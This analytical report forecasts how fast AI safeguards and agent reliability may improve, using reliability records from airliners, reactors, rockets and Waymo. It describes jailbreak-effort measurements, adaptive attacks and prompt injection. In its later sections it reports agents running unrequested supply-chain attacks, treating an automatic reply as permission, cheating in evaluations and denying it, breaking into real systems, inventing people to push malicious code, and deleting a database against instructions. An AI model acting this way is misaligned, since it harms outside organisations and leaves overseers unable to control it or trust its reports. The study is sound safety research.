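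The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raised several objections, described at thevergetoday.pages.dev. One is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so some crashes have fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that empty trips could not explain so large a difference. Another objection is that Waymo had driven only about 0.004 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This is a weak objection for injuries, because the precision of a crash rate depends on how many crashes were observed, not on how much the whole country drives. It is stronger for deaths, because Waymo's record would be slightly too short to pass Kalra and Paddock's test even if it included no deaths.

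The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. Both points make the figures less informative about safety in general, but they matter less for measuring a trend, as long as the comparison stays the same.

The trend is unclear. Waymo reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in 2023, 73 percent fewer by June 2024, according to the same website, and 82 percent fewer by June 2026. Measured from 2024, Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers fell at a pace that would take about 11 years to produce a tenfold drop, but measured from 2023, it did not fall. Waymo also changed its benchmarks and added cities during this time.

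Serious crashes seem to have fallen much faster, but there have been very few. The published percentages imply about two in the first 56.7 million miles and one in the next 215 million, which would mean a tenfold fall in about two years. As with core melts, a constant rate would produce such an early cluster about one time in nine. The older Californian disengagement reports are also inconclusive, since Waymo's rate there showed no clear decline.

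Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, has a simpler theory of progress. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each further "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90 percent to 99 percent is one nine, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent is another. Each one is a tenfold fall in the failure rate, so if a nine costs work W, then after work w

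failure rate = starting rate × 10^(−w/W)

A team that does the same amount of work every year would therefore take the same time to achieve each tenfold fall in the failure rate, or "nine". Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. No published counts back up his recollection, and Tesla's cars still needed a human driver when he left in 2022.

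Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work seems to conflict with the power law of Duane and Crow, in which each tenfold fall in the failure rate needs far more use than the last. Both could hold, because a company can collect rare failures from a growing fleet or create them in simulation, so engineers may spend the same effort on each nine while their cars drive many times further. Airliners fit the rule fairly well, with a tenfold fall about every 25 years both since 1981 and in the last two decades, but nobody has added up the work behind it. The rule also covers only the work of reaching a nine, not of demonstrating it.

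### What the faster cases had in common

Airlines and rocket makers investigate accidents thoroughly and act on the findings. Governments require investigations of airline crashes, and investigators publish their reports, so an aircraft maker can learn from a rival's crash. Airliner designs also change slowly. An airline may fly the same model for thirty years, which gives engineers time to find its rare defects and keeps old lessons useful. The American rockets benefited less from this because their makers kept changing the designs.

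These habits cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuclear industry shares several of them. Regulators investigate reactor accidents in great detail and reactor designs change even more slowly than aircraft, yet costly accidents have shown no clear decline since 1986. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since there is no public list of accidents. A larger reason is probably that the nuclear industry has fewer accidents to learn from. Boeing counted 306 aircraft accidents between 2016 and 2025, of which 275 killed nobody, whereas Wheatley and colleagues expected about one costly nuclear accident a year. An industry can keep correcting itself when it has many survivable failures to study, but if it has only a few disasters it has to rely on near misses and calculation.

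Slow design change also delayed safety gains, because a better design lowered the accident rate only as fast as airlines bought it. In 2025, 37 years after the first generation 4 aircraft entered service, 41 percent of flights still used generation 3.

How fast a technology becomes safer also depends on how unsafe it was at the start. The two rockets improved from one failure in 5 flights to one in 100, mostly because engineers removed defects that appeared almost at once. Airliners have gone from a few fatal accidents per million flights to fewer than one per ten million. A new technology that fails often and visibly may improve as fast as a rocket at first, but that pace is unlikely to last.

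### Calendar time or accumulated use

If safety depends only on accumulated use, a product whose use grows fast will mature in fewer years. Rockets give this some support, since Ariane 5 and Falcon 9 improved by similar amounts over the same number of flights, but Ariane 5 took 22 years to reach its hundredth flight and Falcon 9 took 10. However, two rockets with seven failures between them can't establish a rule, and SpaceX also had later technology and could inspect the boosters it recovered.

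Airliners, by contrast, have recently become safer much faster than the growth in total flights would predict. Boeing counts 998 million flights since 1959, including roughly 270 million in the last ten years. The cumulative total at the midpoint of 2016–2025 was only about 1.4 times the total at the midpoint of 2006–2015. With an α of 0.4 in the power law, that increase would lower the accident rate by about 13 percent, but fatal accidents fell by 60 percent. To explain the whole fall, α would have to be about 2.7, far above the usual range of 0.2 to 0.6. Most of the recent improvement must have come from changes that take calendar time, such as new aircraft, new rules and better training.

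The reactor data are inconclusive on this question. Reactors' total operating time roughly tripled between 1990 and 2014, which would have lowered the accident rate by about a third if α were 0.4. That change is too small to detect with one or two accidents a year.

Accumulated use seems to matter most in a technology's early years, when each batch of flights or miles exposes common defects. Later progress seems to depend more on replacing designs and changing institutions, which heavier use does little to speed up. The table compares the four technologies in the common unit.

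| Technology and failure counted | Period | Change in the rate | Time to a tenfold fall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, fatal accidents per flight | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | −60% | 25 years (95% range 17 to 47) | Mixes new designs with better operation |
| Airliners, all accidents per flight | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | −35% | 53 years | Includes many minor events |
| Reactors, costly accidents per reactor-year | Before 1980 to 1980–2014 | 0.022 to 0.004 | About 35 years | No clear fall since 1986 |
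| Reactors, core melts per reactor-year | Up to 1986 to 1987–2021 | 1 in 2,000 to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 15,000 | 29 to 63 years, or no fall | Three accidents |
| Ariane 5 and Falcon 9, failures per flight | Flights 1–10 to 51–100 | 20% to 1% | About 5 to 12 years | Seven failures, successful rockets only |
| All American rockets, failures per flight | 1980–2015 | Roughly level | No clear fall | Many different rockets |
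| Waymo, injury crashes relative to human drivers | 2024 to 2026 | 27% to 18% of the human rate | About 11 years, or no fall if counted from 2023 | Changing cities and benchmarks |
| Tesla, driving software | About 2017 to 2022 | Two or three nines | 1.7 to 2.5 years | Karpathy's recollection, no published counts |

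## How fast AI safeguards have improved so far

Nobody keeps a record for AI safeguards comparable to airlines' counts of accidents and flights. The evidence comes from a few years of tests, and the results are mixed. Experts need much longer to defeat the safeguards on the best-defended models than they did a few years ago, though they still succeed. AI agents' capabilities have improved faster than their reliability. In one government test, a new model attacked unauthorized targets far more often than its predecessor did.

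### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by attacking them, in cooperation with the developers. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than 7 hours and a new technique, or about 40 times as much effort. Both attacks were meant to get help with biological misuse, and once found, they worked about equally well.

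AISI attributes this progress to extra layers of defence. Developers trained models more carefully to refuse, added programs that monitor conversations in real time, and worked harder to find and fix jailbreaks. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks give an attacker answers about as accurate as those from an equally capable model with no safeguards. The answers may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use, so a successful jailbreak does not necessarily lead to a usable weapon.

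Most of the improvement was in safeguards against biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse, and the developer can't repair copies that other people already have. These models therefore mostly lack the cycle of finding and fixing defects that drives reliability growth.

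Alternatively, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that a jailbreak exposes less of it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training could undo the protection.

### Why effort is not a failure rate

The time an expert needs for a first success doesn't determine how many attackers succeed, which also depends heavily on how long attackers keep trying. The 40-fold rise in expert time over six months therefore doesn't mean that failures fell tenfold about every four months, as it would if the failure rate were inversely proportional to expert time. The table assumes that each attacker works alone, needs exactly as long as AISI's expert, and has the same chance of giving up in every hour.

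| Average time before an attacker gives up | Attackers who last 10 minutes | Attackers who last 7 hours | Fall in the number who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 3% | 30-fold |
| 10 hours | 98% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 40 hours | 99.6% | 84% | 1.2-fold |

The same safeguard improvement stops nearly all casual attackers but hardly any determined ones. Most attackers are also less skilled than AISI's experts, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. The fall for novices working alone could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

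Attackers also share what they find. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took 7 hours to find, everyone else can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. The first model in AISI's comparison was broken using a public weakness of this kind. The number of successful attacks then depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak, and the time experts need to find one doesn't measure that.

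Better attack tools can reduce the effort needed to defeat a safeguard even if the safeguard stays the same. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who needs 7 hours to defeat a safeguard by hand may spend much less time on it with such a tool.

The effort needed to break safeguards is still worth measuring. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. But the length of that delay and the safeguards' failure rate are separate measures, and a forecaster shouldn't convert one into the other.

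### One pair of models and the results of 2026

Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when models of the same age differ as much as these two did. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models with the same automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

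| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The gap between the weakest and strongest models was at least 240-fold, six times the gap between AISI's pair. Comparing an older, well-defended model with a newer, badly defended one would suggest that safeguards were getting worse. Measuring the trend fairly would require the same team to attack every major model with the same requests. The team would also have to report the weakest models as well as the strongest, because an attacker who fails against one model can move to another.

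FAR.AI's researchers think all the weaknesses they found are fixable, because other developers already use defences against each type of attack. If so, developers with the weakest safeguards could improve greatly within a year by copying those with the strongest. That improvement would show how fast developers adopt known defences, but not how fast the best defences improve.

The strongest models also look less secure when skilled people attack them. In 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI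 reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. Its researchers say that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and that they held some attacks back. Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200, far less than $14,000. So someone could find a jailbreak for less than it costs to find one with a single toolkit.

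The 2026 results don't continue the 40-fold rise. If effort had kept growing at that rate, a model released a year after AISI's second one would have taken about 11,000 hours to break, or more than five years of full-time work. The published times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were still measured in hours. Those times are for cyberattacks, where a model has to help with much legitimate work that resembles an attack, so they don't rule out further progress on biology. But the results suggest that the earlier jump came largely from adding missing defences, which a developer can do only once.

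### Manipulated images since 2013

Image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, have the longest record under attack of any machine learning system. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Since 2017 researchers have measured defences on a fairly stable test using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker may change each pixel by up to about 3 percent of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of strong attacks against each defence. The table shows three of its leading entries.

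| Year | Developed by | Correct answers under attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 44% | 56% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 74% | 26% |

Errors roughly halved in seven years. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes about 21 years. Progress also slowed, from about 15 years per tenfold fall before late 2020 to about 30 years afterwards, even though researchers used much larger networks and far more training data.

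A tenfold fall in errors may be impossible on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent, which is also about where people level off, because some of the altered pictures no longer look like their original category. Errors would then stop falling at about 10 percent, but a tenfold fall from the 2017 rate would require 5.6 percent.

The CIFAR-10 record is the closest thing AI safety has to the long accident records of older industries, and forecasters have used it to test their predictions. But it covers a narrow problem, in which researchers know exactly what the attacker may change and can check every answer against a correct label. Chatbots are harder to defend because an attacker can write anything and people may disagree about whether a reply was dangerous. However, chatbot developers can monitor accounts, ban attackers and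 update their filters, which the CIFAR-10 test doesn't allow.

### Defences that fail once attackers adapt

RobustBench was partly a response to defences that had looked much better than they were. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods of detecting manipulated images. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen more. In most of these cases, the inventors had tested their defence against existing attacks, while the critics used their knowledge of the defence to design new ones, called adaptive attacks.

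Defences for language models have repeated the pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

If one year's defence lets through 50 percent of attacks and the next year's lets through 1 percent of the same attacks, the failure rate seems to have fallen 50-fold. But if adaptive attacks then defeat the new defence 90 percent of the time, nothing has improved for a customer who faces a capable attacker. A base rate of improvement should therefore exclude results for defences that only their inventors have tested, however many there are.

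When programmers fix a memory error in software, an attacker who knows about the fix usually gains nothing by trying the same error again. Many AI defences are weaker than this. They block particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness, so an attacker who knows about the defence can get round it.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The user may have asked for nothing harmful, so refusing harmful requests from users does not protect against these attacks.

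The largest public test was a competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI in 2025. People made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3 percent) succeeded. The success rate per attacker can be far higher because an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a developer cut the success rate per attempt tenfold, that chance would still be 28 percent.

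More capable models were not much harder to attack. AISI compared each model's resistance in the competition with its score on a difficult science test and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. Forecasters therefore can't assume that safeguards will improve as fast as the models they protect.

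Government testers have also found serious flaws in finished products. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. The testers at first thought that two ordinary software vulnerabilities were impossible to exploit, but then combined them with an attack on the agent itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combination succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. A count of known vulnerabilities would not have revealed this danger, which came from how the parts worked together.

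In the most recent claim of progress, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI can train a new model on attacks that defeated the previous one. But the adaptive attacks on earlier defences are a reason to wait for tests by people trying to prove OpenAI wrong.

### Agents that fail without an attacker

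Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. In one widely reported case, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University examined whether agents were becoming more dependable as they became more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

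The Princeton group used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, and deliberately made some of the agent's tools fail.

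They used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing each time, robustness whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety measures how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The details are more informative than the overall score:

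| Aspect | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same result on repeated attempts | Little improvement, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Coping with failed tools or changed data formats | Already high for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clear improvement |
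| Telling its own successes from its failures | Better on τ-bench, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Breaking rules in customer service | Much rarer, with wrong charges and refunds the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration (the match between confidence and success) and safety improved because developers deliberately worked on them. This agrees with AISI's view that jailbreak resistance reflects investment. So far, reliability seems to require separate investment.

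The study's overall score is not a failure rate, however, and a forecaster could easily misread it. For each task, the score for getting the same result is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, but so does an agent that fails on all five. An agent that succeeds once in five attempts scores 0.36, and so does one that succeeds four times in five. If a developer turned the first of these into the second, failures would fall fourfold and consistency wouldn't change at all.

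The robustness scores have a similar property, because they divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 50 to 45 percent scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy drops from 90 to 81 percent, although the second agent fails about a third as often. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics this way so that capability wouldn't dominate them. The small gain in their overall score is therefore compatible with a large fall in the number of failed tasks, but it means the remaining failures are still hard to foresee, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

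Rule-breaking is closer to what people usually mean by safety, and the group keeps it out of the overall score so that good averages can't hide rare disasters. But the test was small, with five attempts at each of 26 tasks, which gives an agent 130 chances to commit a severe violation. By the zero-failure formula, a perfect record would rule out only rates above about 2.3 percent, and repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than 130 different tasks would. Another AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

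Benchmark errors can distort a record of how agents' reliability changes over time. Removing the faulty tasks from the original τ-bench improved both measured accuracy and calibration, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solves a task correctly look mistaken and overconfident. If later versions of a benchmark contain fewer errors, agents will seem to become more reliable even if they stay the same.

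### Longer tasks at 80 percent success

Measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, are more encouraging. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. The model's 80 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is shorter and is a better measure of dependability.

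METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure rise with the length of the task. For a task of length L,

failures / successes = (L / H50)^β, where β = ln 4 / ln(H50 / H80)

H50 and H80 are the two horizons, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. We can use the formula to compare how often different models fail at tasks of the same length. The last column below shows the results for three models from 2025, based on METR's original estimates.

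| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied failure rate on 15-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 20% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% |

Opus 4.5 had by far the longest 50 percent horizon, nearly five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 80 percent horizon was less than twice Sonnet's, and shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At the pace these estimates imply, failures on 15-minute tasks would take three to six years to fall tenfold. This range is rough because the margins of error are wide and the record covers only nine months.

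Progress seems to have been faster since then. In May 2026 AISI estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that continued and β stayed between the values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, failures on short tasks would fall tenfold in roughly 14 to 24 months, which would be as fast as any improvement in the history of rockets or driving software.

Changes to the tests make the trend less certain. In January 2026 METR added many tasks, particularly long ones, and its estimate of GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anyone who compared an old model's horizon on the original tasks with a new model's on the revised ones would mistake part of these changes for progress. Cheating by models has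 since become a problem too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that it significantly affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The METR and Princeton results are compatible because METR measures whether agents complete tasks, where progress has been rapid, and the Princeton metrics mostly exclude that progress. Neither measures how often agents cause serious harm. An agent that fails to finish a program usually wastes only time and money, and it may delete something even when it succeeds.

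People may also respond to longer horizons by assigning longer tasks. If they always give an agent work at the limit of its 80 percent horizon, customers will keep seeing it fail one time in five, even as its failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls.

### When the rate rises with capability

Some failure rates have gone up. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity task in a simulated environment and recorded whether it went outside the scope of the test to carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

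Nobody had asked Astra to carry out these attacks. It often requested permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block such activity, so 29.2 percent is not the failure rate of the product customers use. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

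A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it out:

rate of completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If Sol and Astra had each attempted an attack in 35 percent of runs, a rise in the success rate of those attempts from 18 to 83 percent could account for the whole increase. These numbers are hypothetical, but a large rise in skill is plausible. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test in which the models had permission to attack a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. The network had no security staff watching it and contained a configuration mistake that helped the attackers, but both models faced the same test.

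AISI's evidence on attempts somewhat supports this explanation. In July 2026, AISI reported how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, meaning they took an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal. It ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs each, chance could easily explain the gap between the two OpenAI models or between the two Anthropic models.

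AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more. The rates are minimums, because the AI model AISI used to look for cheating may have missed some cases. When asked directly, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

OpenAI's own test points in the opposite direction from AISI's simulation. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, to measure whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in products, Sol exceeded its scope in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none.

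| Test | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | Completed supply-chain attacks that nobody requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face attack | Going beyond the permitted target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's company network | Completed attacks that the task permitted | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Astra was therefore much better or much worse than Sol at staying within its limits, depending on the test. This may be because OpenAI had learned to prevent the kind of failure it saw at Hugging Face, while AISI's simulation gave Astra opportunities of a different kind. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, which appeared only in the longer technical document.

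AISI's result suggests that base rates from older technologies may not apply to AI agents. Improving a Boeing 737 doesn't make it more dangerous, but the skills that make an AI agent more useful can also turn a harmless failed attempt into a successful attack. Even if developers halved the share of runs in which an agent attempts something forbidden, the number of completed attacks would rise if each attempt became three times as likely to succeed. AISI makes a similar point about cheating, which could do more damage as models improve even if its rate stays the same.

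### Incidents on real systems

In 2026 AI agents also got into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after somebody left a test environment connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security.

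AISI also had an incident, the only one of these for which a count of test runs is easy to find. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Investigators then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, which involved seven models, and found that agents in ten runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

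| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in 21 percent of runs, but that may not reflect its usual rate. The 95 percent range of about 10 to 36 percent assumes independent runs, and these were not independent because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so they could reasonably count as a few events or even one.

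The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its scope. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, a gap OpenAI also mentions in its account of Sol's two actions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 21 percent comes from one evaluation in one week, and an agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets has quite different reasons to go outside its scope.

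The other incidents are even harder to turn into a rate, because there is no agreed way to count them. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one failure or 700. A forecaster who counts attacks has to divide by the number of evaluations that could have led to one, while a forecaster who counts agents has to divide by the number of agents that had a similar opportunity.

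The timing of the reports is also a poor guide to the trend. After the Hugging Face attack, developers and testers had a strong reason to search their old records, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. A cluster of disclosures in the second half of 2026 could reflect more capable agents, more testing, a more thorough search, or all three. To separate these causes, testers would have to publish how many evaluations they ran each month, which had internet access, and how many they later checked for unsanctioned actions, including the months when they found nothing.

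## Making the forecast and checking it

If past technologies are a fair guide, there is about a 43 percent chance that accidents by AI agents will fall tenfold per task by the end of 2036, and about a 23 percent chance that successful misuse will fall tenfold per dangerous request. Both figures depend on weights that another forecaster could reasonably set differently, so the weights and the reasons for them appear below.

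In reference class forecasting, a forecaster works out the distribution of outcomes among similar past cases and places the new case within it. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method from Kahneman and Tversky's outside view to estimate the cost of public works, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) presents its first practical use, in transport. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that any later adjustment can reintroduce the forecaster's bias, and recommends adjusting only on strong evidence that the new case is better or worse than the past ones.

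### Weighting the records

An accident here means an agent causes serious damage with no attacker involved. Misuse means a model gives help above a stated level of danger. The forecast leaves out loss of control because it might happen only once.

The records from earlier technologies and from AI itself fall roughly into four groups.

| Group, with examples | Median time to a tenfold fall | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Weight for accidents | Weight for misuse |
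|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: new rockets, Android's memory errors, agents' failures on short tasks | 5 years | 50% | 84% | 98% | 35% | 10% |
| Steady: repair of old vulnerabilities, Waymo's injury crashes | 12 years | 11% | 40% | 77% | 30% | 25% |
| Slow: airliners, manipulated images | 25 years | 1% | 10% | 37% | 15% | 25% |
| Level: new open-source code, American rockets as a whole, costly reactor accidents since 1986 | No fall | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

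The percentages in the first three rows come from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t / m) / 0.7)

T is the time to a tenfold fall, m is the group's median, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The value 0.7 is a judgment that puts 95 percent of the probability within a factor of about four of the median, which is roughly how far the records in a group differ once their margins of error are included.

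For accidents, the fast group gets the largest weight because agents are new and still fail often, as early rockets did. Developers can also prevent some accidents by using software outside the model to enforce precise limits. The level group gets a fifth of the weight because more skilled agents can complete forbidden actions that less skilled ones would attempt and fail.

For misuse, however, the slow group gets more weight. Attackers adapt, and the only long record of machine learning under attack, which covers manipulated images, is in that group. The fastest improvements in software also came from precise rules, and nobody has a precise rule for what a filter should block.

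The chance that accidents become ten times rarer by the end of 2036 is the weighted sum of the ten-year column:

0.35 × 84% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.20 × 0% ≈ 43%

The same calculation for misuse gives 21 percent, before any allowance for a new invention. These forecasts depend heavily on the choice of weights. Someone who trusts the fast records less might move ten points of weight from the fast group to the level group, which would lower the figure for accidents from 43 to 34 percent. Putting all the weight on one group could give anything from zero to 84 percent, depending on the group.

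### What each new model does to the trend

Each new AI model can undo some of the repairs made to the one before. Let r be the share of the failure rate that remains when engineers have finished repairing a model, and let s be how many times worse its successor starts. Each release then multiplies the rate by r × s. With m releases a year,

T = ln 10 / (−m × ln(r × s))

Suppose repairs halve a model's failure rate before its successor arrives, and the successor starts at 1.6 times the repaired model's rate. Each release then starts with 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 times the failure rate of the one before. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes about 10.3 releases, or 3.4 years at three releases a year. The table varies only the 1.6 multiplier.

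| How the successor starts, compared with the repaired model | Rate left after each release | Time to a tenfold fall at three releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.5 | 1.1 years |
| 1.6 times worse | 0.8 | 3.4 years |
| 1.8 times worse | 0.9 | 7.3 years |
| 1.9 times worse | 0.95 | 15 years |
| 2 times worse | 1 | Never |
| 2.5 times worse | 1.25 | Never, and the rate nearly doubles every year |

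All these inputs are illustrative. The conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show how little anyone knows about the real values.

A modest difference in s is enough to move a product from the fast group to the level one, so both should keep substantial weight. The pace of releases also matters. If engineers need four months to halve the failure rate and the developer releases a model every two months, 71 percent of the original rate remains at the next release, instead of 50 percent. If each successor still starts 1.6 times worse, the rate would rise by 13 percent per release and double in about a year. Smaller steps between models would probably cause smaller setbacks, so faster releases may raise the rate less than this.

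### Problems that have no remedy yet

The misuse forecast gives 40 percent weight to the level group, in which failures never become ten times rarer. That is too pessimistic if somebody invents a remedy, as the makers of memory-safe languages did for memory errors. But to allow for such an invention, the forecaster needs a probability for something that has never happened.

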